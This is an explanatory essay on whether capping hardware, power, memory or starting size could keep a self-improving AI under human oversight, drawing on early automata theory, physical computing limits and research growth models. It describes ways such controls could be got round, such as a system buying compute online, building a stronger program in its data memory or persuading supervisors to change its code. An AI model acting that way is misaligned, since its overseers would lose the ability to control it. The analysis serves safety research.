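# Can limits on hardware and starting size bound a self-improving AI?

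## The proposal and where it came from

In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves itself or its successor, and the improved version is better at making the next improvement. If each round comes faster than the last, the process becomes an intelligence explosion, and the people who started it may have little time to inspect the result or stop it. One proposal for keeping such a system under human oversight focuses more on the equipment than on the program. It would start the system small and run it only on a modest machine.

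A system's substrate is the equipment it runs on: processors, memory, the connections between them and the power supply. A hardware limit is a deliberate cap on processors, memory, power or total computing work. A developer might set one for a single machine, or a government might set one for everybody. Starting size covers the hardware, the program and the learned parameters (the numbers a system adjusts as it learns from data) that the system has before it begins to improve itself.

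### The argument and its two forms

Written out, the argument has four steps.

1. Intellectual work, research on AI included, takes computation.
2. A small machine supplies little computation.
3. So a system that starts small and stays on a small machine can do only modest things.
4. People can supervise a system that can do only modest things, and switch it off if they have to.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two steps. The third is the weak one, because a machine's abilities depend on its program as well as its speed, and because "stays" is a claim about how the system and its owners will behave in the future.

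The proposal comes in two forms, which fail in different ways. The threshold form holds that a system that starts small enough will stay below the bootstrap threshold, the point above which improvements feed further improvements and below which they die out. Suppose a system below the threshold finds a change that makes it 10% better at research, the improved version finds one worth 5%, and the next finds one worth 2.5%. If this pattern continues, the total gain levels off at a little over 20%.

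In the ceiling form, the system may improve itself a great deal, but it soon reaches a ceiling, the most capability its hardware could support with the best possible software. Every fixed machine has a ceiling because it has finite memory and performs finitely many operations a second. The claim that the ceiling is low enough to be safe is separate and much stronger, since the ceiling could be a thousand times above human ability.

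### Early thresholds: von Neumann and Turing

The threshold idea goes back at least to the mathematician John von Neumann in 1948. His *General and Logical Theory of Automata* starts from a puzzle. Organisms reproduce without losing complexity, and over long stretches of evolution their descendants have become more complex. Yet a machine that builds another machine must contain a description of the product and the means to carry it out, which seems to imply that machines can build only things simpler than themselves.

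Von Neumann's answer was a design on paper. Automaton A builds whatever machine an instruction describes, and automaton B copies instructions. A controller, C, has A build the machine and B copy the instruction, then puts the copy inside the new machine and releases it. If the combination A + B + C is given an instruction that describes A + B + C, it produces a working duplicate of itself, instruction included. If the instruction also describes another machine, it builds that too. Von Neumann concluded that "complication" is degenerative below a certain minimum level, where automata produce only simpler automata, but that above this level complication "can become self-supporting and even increasing". According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, an Indiana University text, he presented the overall theory in five lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949.

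Von Neumann's design supports the hardware proposal less than it may seem to. The automaton floats in a reservoir that never runs short of parts, and without it the automaton could build nothing, however complex it was. To build something larger than itself, it also needs a larger instruction, which somebody has to supply. Chance alterations to the instruction can act as mutations, though von Neumann expected them to be usually lethal. He had shown that a machine can build something no simpler than itself, but not that it can invent a better machine.

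Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, drew a similar line for minds. He compared them to an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. A neutron entering a pile below critical size causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a big enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A few are "supercritical" and turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical too, and left the question open. He classed the passage among "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than convincing arguments.

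If each idea leads on average to half of another, one idea yields two in total, counting itself (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on). If the average is 0.99, it yields a hundred. Both chains die out, so both count as subcritical. This matters for safety because a system kept just under the bootstrap threshold may still improve enormously.

Although an atomic pile goes critical because of its size, Turing thought the problem for machines was "mainly one of programming". He would have been surprised if a machine needed more than 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits of storage (about 125 megabytes) to do well at his imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. He also thought the machines of 1950 were already fast enough, since their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He suggested writing a small program for a child's mind, with "rather little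 mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and then educating it, so the program's starting size would be a poor guide to what it became.

### From the explosion to the seed

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from the British mathematician Irving John Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and an intelligence explosion would follow. Good called the first such machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

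Good expected a big, expensive machine with a vast number of parts working at once. Such hardware seems easier to control, but his other remarks suggest that an effective limit would be hard to set. He allowed that the brain might perform far more operations than a computer made of reliable components would need. He thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intelligence, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He gave no calculation, but if the figure is roughly right, a limit that permits human-level work and little beyond it must allow less than twice the spending that human-level work requires. He also discussed a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its own replacement. He wrote that this would be no great obstacle because the machine could improve itself gradually "by acquiring new equipment".

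In Good's account, the explosion begins with a machine that already outdoes every human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, lowered the starting point to a seed AI, a hypothetical first system just capable enough to begin recursive self-improvement. In a November 1999 mailing-list message, he said he had published the term more than eight months earlier. The definition under discussion was an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. *Seed AI*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, credits him with the term and says the initial program would likely have minimal intelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* likewise describes a system that can improve itself without first reaching human level.

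If that is possible, the bootstrap threshold could lie well below the point at which a system looks impressive. Nobody knew where it lay, and Yudkowsky (2001) argued in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* that forecasters and safety engineers should guess in opposite directions. A cautious forecaster assumes that self-improvement takes off only near human intelligence, while a cautious engineer assumes that a self-modifying system with no general intelligence at all can start an open-ended build-up. He compared this to planning a toll bridge, where revenue forecasts should count on half the expected traffic but the structure should be designed for ten times as much.

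Yudkowsky therefore ruled out safety measures that depend on the AI having limited intelligence. He wrote that they might work very well in the short term but "will fail utterly in the long term", partly because an AI can add computing power. This objection is strong if a hardware limit is meant to work permanently, but much weaker if it only has to work for a while. He also saw a danger in starting too small. If an AI is stupid enough when it begins to improve itself rapidly, he doubted that any amount of programming or training could give it mental structures that would survive the process, and a friendly disposition would have to be one of those structures.

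### Stunting and artificial stupidity

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called deliberately limiting an AI's abilities "stunting". He classed it as a capability control method, which restricts what an AI can do, as opposed to motivation selection, which shapes what it tries to do. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, he worried that a system stunted too much would be useless, while one stunted too little could improve itself out of its developer's control. The range between too much and too little may be narrow, and an owner whose system is safe but useless has a motive to raise the limit.

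The same guide also warns that a stunted AI may fall behind an unconstrained one built by someone less careful. On that view, stunting is like slowing down research, which helps while people look for something better. More hopefully, the guide suggests that a controlled system could do enough useful work to help bring about a more stable situation.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, tried to say where the limits should go. Their subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and their rule was to hold it at or below the human level, resource by resource:

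- For storage, they put the brain at no more than 10<sup>15</sup> bits and recommended far less, about 10<sup>7</sup>. They called anything over 10 gigabytes unsafe, because the compressed text of English Wikipedia took up about 12, and a system with that on board would have direct access to a great store of human knowledge.
- For working memory, they proposed two or three pointers into the long-term store, in imitation of the few items a person can hold in mind at once.
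- For processing, they suggested artificial delays, such as the 100 milliseconds people need for a complex image, and longer delays for decisions with more possible outcomes.
- For clock speed, they considered the roughly 10 cycles a second of brain rhythms and dropped the idea, since the brain does so much more in parallel than a processor does.

The storage figure rests on a doubtful reading of Turing. Trazzi and Yampolskiy took 10<sup>7</sup> from him as enough to pass his test, but he was describing what engineers could readily build in 1950. He gave the upper figure of 10<sup>9</sup> for satisfactory play.

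In their more interesting concession, about operations per second, they granted the main objection to the hardware limits they favour. They cited an upper estimate of 10<sup>17</sup> for the brain, but pointed out that a machine held below the brain's true rate might still be unsafe. Evolution shaped the brain for particular tasks, and its methods may not be the most efficient, so a machine with better methods could do more with fewer operations. A hardware-limited AI might think at human speed and still be, in their phrase, "qualitatively superintelligent".

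So Trazzi and Yampolskiy added limits in software. They proposed forbidding the system to rewrite its own code and encrypting the code to make that harder. They also proposed building in some human biases, such as the planning fallacy (people's habit of underestimating how long things take), which they hoped would spoil any plan for a takeover. Supervisors should be able to see which processes are running and how much computing power each one uses. Trazzi and Yampolskiy addressed the worry that the system might talk people into changing its code by replying that a system of at most human intelligence would lack superhuman powers of persuasion. This is weak reassurance, because ordinary people often talk others into things. The ban on rewriting also has a gap. A commenter under the reading-group guide pointed out that a system barred from changing its own program could build a stronger one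 in the memory where it keeps its data.

They acknowledge several weaknesses. The scheme applies only if brain-like neural networks are the first route to AGI. Preventing self-improvement may be very difficult, and may conflict with corrigibility, a system's openness to correction by its operators. Perhaps no system under such heavy constraints can be generally intelligent, which is Bostrom's difficulty again. No one could extend the design into a safe superintelligence. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) later classed the scheme as "substrate management", with both regulatory and technical sides.

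### What a limit can cap

Engineers count computing work in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s, the number of such operations per second, measures a machine's speed. For *n* identical machines, each of speed *s*, all running flat out for a time *t*,

total computing work = *n* × *s* × *t*.

A developer or a regulator can cap any of the three factors, or their product. A cap on electrical power limits speed, since every operation uses energy, but the same cap allows more speed as chips become more efficient. Memory limits the size of the program and the number of parameters the machine can keep readily available, and running for longer makes up for a lack of memory less easily than for a lack of speed.

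Training compute, the computing work used to create a model, could also be capped. Trazzi and Yampolskiy wrote about the running system and did not separate training compute from running compute, the work used each time the model operates. The two can differ enormously. In an invented example, a model needs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train and 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP to produce each word. A machine that manages 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s can run the model at a hundred words a second, but would have needed 10<sup>10</sup> seconds, more than 300 years, to train it.

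A cap on the machine that runs a model therefore does not limit how much computing was used to create it, so a small computer may hold a model that took a very large one to produce. A cap on training does not restrict how many copies run afterwards or for how long. Each stage needs its own limit, and self-improvement blurs the line between them, because a system that is supposedly just running can use its operations to train a successor.

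Growth can get past a limit in three ways. The first is better software on the same machine. Software efficiency is how much capability a system gets from a fixed amount of computing work, so when it doubles, one capped machine can do what used to take two. Better software brings the system closer to the ceiling, and perhaps over the bootstrap threshold, but doesn't raise the ceiling, which already assumes the best possible software. How fast this happens depends partly on the returns to research, written *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. It also depends on whether there is a compute bottleneck, a limit on research progress that arises because experiments need computing power and more researchers, human or AI, cannot replace it.

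The second way is more running time. Without a limit on running time, a cap on speed only delays the machine. At a hundredth of the speed, it needs a hundred days to do a day's work, but it finishes if nobody stops it and the problem fits in its memory.

The third way is to add machines, which changes the substrate itself, so the old ceiling no longer applies. Trazzi and Yampolskiy conceded that limited initial hardware does not really restrict a system that can buy computing power online. Its owners can also rent a second machine because the first one was useful, and whether any rule would stop them depends on law and enforcement as much as on engineering.

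## What physics and mathematics say about the most a fixed machine can do

If nobody adds a machine, the existing limit on what the AI can do still holds. A watt of power supports only a limited amount of ordinary computing, and a memory of a given size can hold only so many different programs. It is much harder to establish how high that limit is, and several of the theorems people cite bound something other than useful ability.

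### How much computing a watt can buy

When a computer erases a bit, it must give off a little heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum in 1961. Before the erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is certainly 0. Thermodynamics requires the surroundings to take up the disorder that the memory has lost. The minimum energy is

*E* = *kT* ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10<sup>-23</sup> joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, about room temperature, *E* comes to 2.9 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules. A computer that draws 450 watts spends 450 joules a second, so it can erase at most about 1.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> bits a second.

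Comparing a real graphics card with that figure requires an assumption about how many bits an arithmetic operation erases. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, estimates about ten. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one erases eight bits, and the intermediate steps erase a few more. At ten erasures per operation, 450 watts could support 1.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s. Forethought estimates that today's chips perform about 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per joule. A 450-watt card with that efficiency performs 4.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, about 3.5 million times below the limit. A gaming card that performs 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second on 32-bit numbers, at perhaps 40 erasures each, is about 40 million times below its limit.

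These multiples show how much room a cap on power leaves for more efficient chips. If the cap fixes the chips themselves, the hardware bound is the card's rated speed, which is far lower, and any further gain has to come from software.

Even with a cap on power, Landauer's limit does not bound all computation, because it applies only to erasing information. An ordinary logic gate takes in two bits and puts out one, so it loses information about its inputs. A reversible gate keeps enough information in its outputs to recover the inputs. A computer made of such gates could save its intermediate results, copy out the answer, and then run backwards to clear its working memory without erasing anything. It would need more memory and would have to run slowly to keep its heat low. No reversible machine competes with ordinary chips today, but thermodynamics sets no minimum heat for a reversible operation,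 so better engineering could in principle exceed the figure of 1.6 × 10<sup>22</sup>. Cooling the computer lowers the minimum energy per erasure, but even an ideal refrigerator would use up the energy saved.

### How much computing matter can do

Quantum mechanics sets limits that apply even to reversible machines. In the 1960s Hans Bremermann argued that a computer of mass *m* can process at most *mc*²/*h* bits a second, where *c* is the speed of light and *h* is Planck's constant. For one kilogram, this is 1.4 × 10<sup>50</sup>. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd used a later theorem that a system of energy *E* needs at least *h*/(4*E*) seconds to pass from one state to a clearly different one. If all the mass of a one-kilogram computer counts as energy, it can perform at most 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second, four times Bremermann's figure.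 In a volume of one litre, it could hold about 10<sup>31</sup> bits.

Lloyd's "ultimate laptop" would run at about a billion degrees and resemble what he called "a small piece of the Big Bang". *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* takes gravity into account and lowers Lloyd's figure a thousandfold for a computer that works in parallel. For one that works in sequence, it lowers the figure a billionfold, to 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second. The figure falls to 10<sup>39</sup> for a more realistic sequential device that stores its bits in atomic nuclei. That is still about 10<sup>23</sup> times the speed of the graphics card, so these bounds prove that a ceiling exists but give no practical help in setting a limit.

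A self-improving system might stop improving well before it reaches the limits set by physics and mathematics. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists several possible reasons. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics permits, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best program that uses the same amount of computing. The available training data may lack what some skills require. Improvement may also stall early because of a weakness in the initial system. Ord uses these examples to counter the habit of assuming that an intelligence explosion would continue until it reached perfect rationality.

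A hardware limit cannot count on these lower ceilings, because most of them come from a particular method rather than from the machine. Neural networks may stop improving at some point, but a system that finds a better kind of program can run it on the same processors. Schaul (2024) argues in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* that whatever a system cannot change about itself caps its long-run performance, so letting it modify more of itself can only raise the cap, unless the changes disturb its learning. Trazzi and Yampolskiy's ban on self-rewriting would therefore keep a system below its machine's ceiling for as long as the ban held.

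### Finite memory

A memory of *n* bits can be in 2<sup>*n*</sup> different states, so three bits allow eight. A self-improving AI's program, learned parameters and working notes together make up one such state. If each improvement must leave the AI in a better state than any before it, no state can occur twice, so an AI with fixed memory can improve at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 times.

The number of states a fixed memory can have is far too large to reassure anyone. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd calculated how many elementary operations the universe can have performed since it began. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) gives the result as 10<sup>120</sup>. A memory of 400 bits (50 bytes) has more states than that. For the 10<sup>9</sup> bits that Turing thought sufficient for his imitation game, the number of states has about 300 million digits.

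Memory limits knowledge much more tightly than it limits the number of improvements. The same 10<sup>9</sup> bits could hold about one per cent of the compressed English Wikipedia that worried Trazzi and Yampolskiy, and rewriting the software would not make room for the rest. An engineer could use this bound more easily than any other in physics and mathematics. But it does not restrict how well the system reasons with the knowledge it can store, and it fails as soon as the system finds more storage. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, notes that any outside memory a system can write to becomes part of the system.

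He also drew a stronger conclusion from finite memory, that a system simulating itself completely would need all its memory for the simulation and have none left to record the result. This rules out complete self-simulation. But an engineer who speeds up a program seldom simulates the whole of it, and a self-improving system could likewise test one component at a time.

### Problems that better software cannot shorten

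Yampolskiy's paper gathers many other arguments against unlimited self-improvement. The one most favourable to a hardware limit comes from complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and NP is the class of problems whose answers a program can check that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems lie outside P, though nobody has proved it. Yampolskiy argues that if they are right, some kinds of problem will only ever be solvable approximately, and improvements will come from more hardware and not from higher intelligence.

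If the fastest possible method for solving a puzzle takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps for *n* pieces, the graphics card above could solve a puzzle of 68 pieces in a day, at one step per operation. Solving one of 78 pieces in a day would take about a thousand such cards. Better software could not reduce that number, because the method is already the fastest possible, so a limit on hardware also limits the size of such puzzles that an AI can solve in a given time.

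The argument assumes that P and NP differ, and it concerns exact answers to the hardest cases. Yampolskiy goes too far when he attributes all further improvement to hardware, because a better approximate method also gives better answers on the same machine until somebody finds the best one. Few tasks that bear on safety need an exact optimum. Someone planning a fraud or designing a chip needs only a good enough solution. People face the same hard problems with slower brains, so a system could be subject to every limit in complexity theory and still outdo its supervisors.

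A proof by Mahoney limits how much a program can gain in algorithmic complexity by rewriting itself. Algorithmic complexity is the length of the shortest description from which a computer could reconstruct the program. If each version writes the next with no outside input, anyone can reconstruct version *n* from the first version and the number *n*, so the complexity rises no faster than the logarithm of *n*. After a million rewrites, it has risen by at most roughly 20 bits. The program could still become much more capable, because a short description can specify a very capable program that takes enormous work to find, and the bound does not measure that work.

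The other is an attempted proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. The reasoning is that if a program that cannot solve some problem rewrites itself and then solves it, the rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along. This argument depends on ignoring time. A program that would need a thousand years to solve a problem may spend one year finding a method that solves it in a day.

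Yampolskiy also cites theorems that limit what a system can verify. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, such as high intelligence. By Löb's theorem, a sufficiently expressive system of logic cannot prove its own soundness unless it is inconsistent. A self-improving system that required proof before each change might therefore get stuck. If it relied on tests instead, as human engineers do, it could continue but might make mistakes. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) describes one such mistake, in which an edit raises the system's score on the available evidence but destroys the conditions it needs to learn reliably. These results limit how certain a system can be about its own changes, and a system that cannot check its changes is not obviously safe.

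Yampolskiy concluded that "we are currently probably very far from reaching" the bounds, and that a system that came near them would still look like a superintelligence to us.

### Whether intelligence has a maximum

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, came closer to endorsing the ceiling form of the proposal. He imagined a society of software minds running on a fixed amount of hardware, and thought an intelligence explosion there "seems implausible", even with better algorithms. The society would still produce inventions and fashions, and it might change abruptly or collapse. This was a judgement, and he did not calculate how much better the algorithms could become.

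In his formal argument, intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent's score, which lies between zero and one, is its expected performance averaged over all the environments it might face, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. An ideal agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. At face value, this makes an intelligence explosion impossible, because no agent can exceed that score.

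Hutter illustrated the idea with games. In a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, a perfect strategy would be easy to learn, and faster computers would not improve on it. Chess also has a perfect strategy, searching every line of play to the end, but this takes far too much computing, so chess programs can only approach it. Hutter also showed that the same progress can look like a plateau on one scale and an explosion on another. If a program's intelligence *I* rises towards 1, then 1/(1 − *I*) rises towards infinity. For example, 0.9 becomes 10, and 0.999 becomes 1,000.

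The upper bound on the score is the same for a pocket calculator as for a computer the size of a planet, because it is the score of AIXI, which would need infinite computing power. The bound therefore can't be used to show that a small machine is safer than a large one. Nobody knows where humans fall on the scale. Hutter doubted that we are near the top but could not rule it out. He also accepted that a tiny lead in score might decide which of two agents survives or holds power.

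### Learning from one's own output

If a machine is sealed off as well as limited, it may run short of information before it runs short of computing. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, examined the simplest closed loop, in which a model generates text and a successor learns to imitate it. Let *Q* be the probabilities that the old model assigns to possible texts, and *R* those of the new one. Training tries to reduce the expected loss,

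*H*(*Q*) + *D*(*Q*‖*R*).

The successor cannot change *H*(*Q*), the unpredictability of the old model's output. *D*(*Q*‖*R*) measures how far *R* departs from *Q*. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so the best possible successor is an exact copy.

Finite samples make the outcome worse. If each generation consists of *N* random draws from the one before, then diversity, measured as the chance that two draws differ, falls on average by a fraction 1/*N* per generation. With 1,000 draws, half of it disappears in about 700 generations. Experimenters have seen related decay in real models.

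Outside information can stop the decay even if its share of each generation's training shrinks towards zero. Zenil and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim that this share must stay above some fixed minimum. If the shares run 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the model still converges on the truth, because their sum grows without limit. Shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on shrink too fast, and half of the original error remains for ever.

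The result limits only training whose sole goal is imitation, and it does not lower the limit on what the machine can do. Zenil and colleagues say that it does not apply to a training loop in which something independent of the model determines what counts as better. The rules of the game do this in self-play, a proof checker does it in mathematics, and a clock that times the code does it in programming. All of these fit on a small computer, so a sealed machine could use them to improve at games, proofs and programming, and programming includes much of the work of improving itself.

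A more general law, the data-processing inequality, does apply to every sealed system. No computation can yield more information about the outside world than its inputs contained. A machine with no instruments cannot discover an unreported earthquake by thinking. But it may still have much to learn from the information it already holds. Zenil and colleagues give the example of a marker hidden at one of *n* positions in a table the learner already has. With 1,024 positions, finding the marker provides 10 bits of information. A learner with time to inspect only half the table gains 5.5 bits on average, while one with more time can gain all 10 from the same table. A system that starts with a large store of human knowledge may be able to keep learning from it in this way for decades.

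### What self-modification can compute

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves a limit on systems that may rewrite their solver, their training procedure and even the part that does the rewriting, provided a computer can carry out each change. An ordinary program with the same outside resources could have answered, from the start, all the yes-or-no questions that the whole process can reliably answer, because a single program can simulate the entire history, including the rewrites. No amount of revision will let such a system solve the halting problem, the task of deciding for every program whether it eventually stops.

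The theorem places no limit on running time or memory, so by its standard a 1950 computer with unlimited tape is equal to a modern data centre. Lu therefore writes that it puts no quantitative upper bound on practical improvement, and gives the example of a system that keeps storing answers so that it can respond quickly to more and more questions. Ord points out that every finite computer is equivalent to a very large look-up table, so the distinction between classes of computable problem disappears on a real machine.

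*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, proves that a self-modifying program of a suitable kind can in principle reach any source code in a finite number of working steps. This theorem also ignores the limits of a real machine, but it means we cannot rely on a system's starting program to logically confine it to a small set of programs.

*A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (2026) combines Lu's result with the limits on checking and on information, and warns against reading the combination as "capability cannot grow". *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, discusses Lu's theorem and an earlier version of Zenil's result alongside Jafari and colleagues' conditions for ruling out runaway growth. It notes that none of these results bounds the effect of limited self-improvement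 combined with human direction. That description fits a system on a capped machine whose owner wants results from it well.

### An estimate of the room that remains

Since the theorems leave the height of the ceiling open, the alternative is to estimate it. Forethought's note, published in March 2025, tried to do so in powers of ten of "effective compute", which multiplies the amount of hardware computing by software efficiency. For software, it reasoned from the cost of training:

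1. A human lifetime of learning takes about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, if the brain's activity counts as computing.
2. GPT-6, then a future model from OpenAI, would take 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP to train, assuming that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 matched the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4.
3. If each of those operations were as useful as one of the brain's, the model would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, which leaves at least five powers of ten to gain.
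4. The brain is no optimum. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and evolution searched blindly under biological constraints. Forethought took from Davidson and Houlden a further four to ten powers of ten for such factors.

The total headroom is 9 to 15 powers of ten, with a midpoint of 12. For chips, Forethought used an estimate that present technology could become 200 times more energy efficient, a gain of about two powers of ten, and put the distance to Landauer's limit at about six powers of ten. How much of this headroom remains under a hardware limit depends on what the limit holds fixed.

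| What the limit holds fixed | Gains still open | Forethought's estimate, in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| The chips | Software | About 12 (9 to 15) |
| The power supply | Software and more efficient chips | About 14 with present chip technology, 18 near Landauer's limit |
| Nothing | Software, better chips and more chips | About 23 with solar power collected on Earth, 32 with the sun's whole output |

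Forethought calls the work a "rough research note" and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. The software figure is sensitive to its assumptions. If GPT-6 had needed 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP instead of 10<sup>29</sup>, the same reasoning would give 7 to 13. The figure also depends on how good a benchmark the brain is, and it counts operations but ignores memory, which might limit a small machine before operations do. Forethought estimated only how far progress could go, setting aside human constraints. It acknowledged that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before any physical limit did.

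The width of the range matters more than its midpoint. If the 450-watt card had enough memory, training the imagined GPT-6 on it would take about 700,000 years with today's software. Improving the software by five powers of ten, which would only match the brain, would cut that to seven years. Improving it by nine powers of ten, the bottom of Forethought's range, would cut it to about six hours.

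## Whether self-improvement can run away on fixed hardware, according to growth models

Forethought's middle estimate of 12 powers of ten comes to about 40 doublings of software efficiency on the same chips. The estimate doesn't show whether a self-improving system could get through them, or how fast. Each improvement in software makes the system a better researcher, but it also uses up an easy idea, and the remaining ideas take more work. Economists had already built models of research with both effects, and several researchers have adapted them to AI.

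### The basic model

The key number is *r*, the returns to research. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, treats its value as an empirical question. If *r* is 2, doubling the total research effort to date makes the software four times as efficient. If *r* is 0.5, total effort must quadruple to double efficiency.

Suppose that the hardware is fixed and an AI does all the research. Each time software efficiency doubles, two things change:

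1. The next doubling needs more work. Since one doubling of total effort gives *r* doublings of efficiency, one doubling of efficiency takes 1/*r* doublings of effort. Each round therefore needs 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much new effort as the round before.
2. The AI works twice as fast, because the same machine can now run twice as many copies of it.

Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives the time each doubling takes, as a multiple of the last:

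2<sup>1/*r*</sup> / 2 = 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup>.

For *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the one before, so progress slows but never stops. For *r* = 1, every doubling takes the same time. For *r* = 2, each takes 0.71 times as long as the one before. If the first takes one unit of time, the next takes 0.71, then 0.5, then 0.35, and the infinite series adds up to about 3.4 units. In the model, the software becomes infinitely efficient by then.

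No real machine can do that, because its efficiency has a ceiling. To show how much the ceiling matters, this example sets it arbitrarily at 13 doublings, an 8,192-fold gain in efficiency, and assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Each doubling takes, relative to the last | The 13th doubling takes | All 13 take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | About 18 years | About 67 years |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 6.5 years |
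| 2 | 0.71 | About 3 days | About 20 months |

With *r* = 2, growth is explosive but bounded. The ceiling eventually stops growth but doesn't slow it beforehand. The last six doublings, which multiply efficiency by 64, take about seven weeks, so a supervisor could see fairly steady gains for a year and a half and then have less than two months to react.

### What a smaller machine changes in the model

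The size of the machine does not appear in the formula for the multiple. It matters for how long the first doubling takes.

Let *E* be the total research effort to date, in researcher-years, and let *L* be the number of researchers whose work the machine can do at the start. If *r* is above 1, adding up the shrinking doubling times gives the date at which the curve becomes vertical:

time to runaway = *E* / (*L* × (*r* − 1)).

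Suppose the field has put in 100,000 researcher-years and *r* is 2. A data centre that does the work of 10,000 researchers would reach the vertical part of the curve in ten years. A machine that does the work of ten researchers would need 10,000 years, so it would not be a concern for a long time even though it is also above the bootstrap threshold.

This is the best support that growth models give for a hardware limit, but it depends on the small machine doing all the work itself. If other people keep publishing better methods, the machine can copy them. If its starting program is unusually poor, it can also make easy gains that the rest of the field made long ago.

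Ord writes the same model as an equation for the rate at which software efficiency *A* improves:

d*A*/d*t* = *δC*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>1 + *λ* − *β*</sup>.

Here *C* is the computing power devoted to research and *δ* is a constant for research productivity. *λ*, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles their output. *β* accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. The returns to research are *r* = *λ*/*β*. Growth runs away when the exponent on *A* exceeds 1, which happens exactly when *λ* exceeds *β*, or equivalently when *r* exceeds 1. Computing power multiplies the whole expression and doesn't change the exponent.

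Ord also points out that *A* measures efficiency, so the equation describes a "labour explosion", in which a machine runs more and more copies of researchers who never become cleverer. A real system could put some of its effort into becoming cleverer, so he regards the model as something of a lower bound on what might happen.

### Power caps and superlinear feedback

A more general version of the argument drops the economics and asks only how steeply the rate of improvement rises with capability. In Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, the result concerns a system whose capability *I* always grows at a rate of at least *aI*<sup>*p*</sup>, where *a* is a positive constant. If *p* is greater than 1, capability becomes infinite no later than

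*T* = *I*<sub>0</sub><sup>1 − *p*</sup> / (*a*(*p* − 1)),

where *I*<sub>0</sub> is the starting capability. With *I*<sub>0</sub> = 1, *a* = 0.1 per year and *p* = 2, that is ten years. If growth is never faster than *aI*<sup>*p*</sup> with *p* at most 1, capability cannot become infinite in finite time. The basic model above fits this scheme with *p* = 2 − 1/*r* (taking *λ* as 1), so *r* = 2 corresponds to *p* = 1.5.

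Jafari and colleagues then ask what a power cap can achieve. They write the rate of improvement as at most

Φ(*I*) × *φ*.

The factor *φ* is the rate at which the hardware can process information, which is limited by whichever is scarcest of power, memory bandwidth and external bandwidth. Φ(*I*) is how much a system of capability *I* gains from each unit of processing. A cap on power limits *φ*, which prevents runaway growth if Φ grows no faster than in proportion to *I*. If Φ grows faster than that, feedback from better algorithms can be enough for runaway growth "even with frozen resources". With Φ(*I*) = *I*², for example, halving the power doubles the time the model takes to reach infinite capability.

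The paper's opening summary gives that condition little attention and presents power caps as controls "with provable guarantees". The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because it rules out only infinite capability in finite time, which a machine with finite memory could never reach anyway. It permits exponential growth to any level. In one of the paper's case studies, capability outgrows every fixed exponential and still counts as "nonsingular". A supervisor needs a bound on how capable the system will be by some date. That bound depends on the constants as much as on the exponent, and Jafari and colleagues do not estimate the constants.

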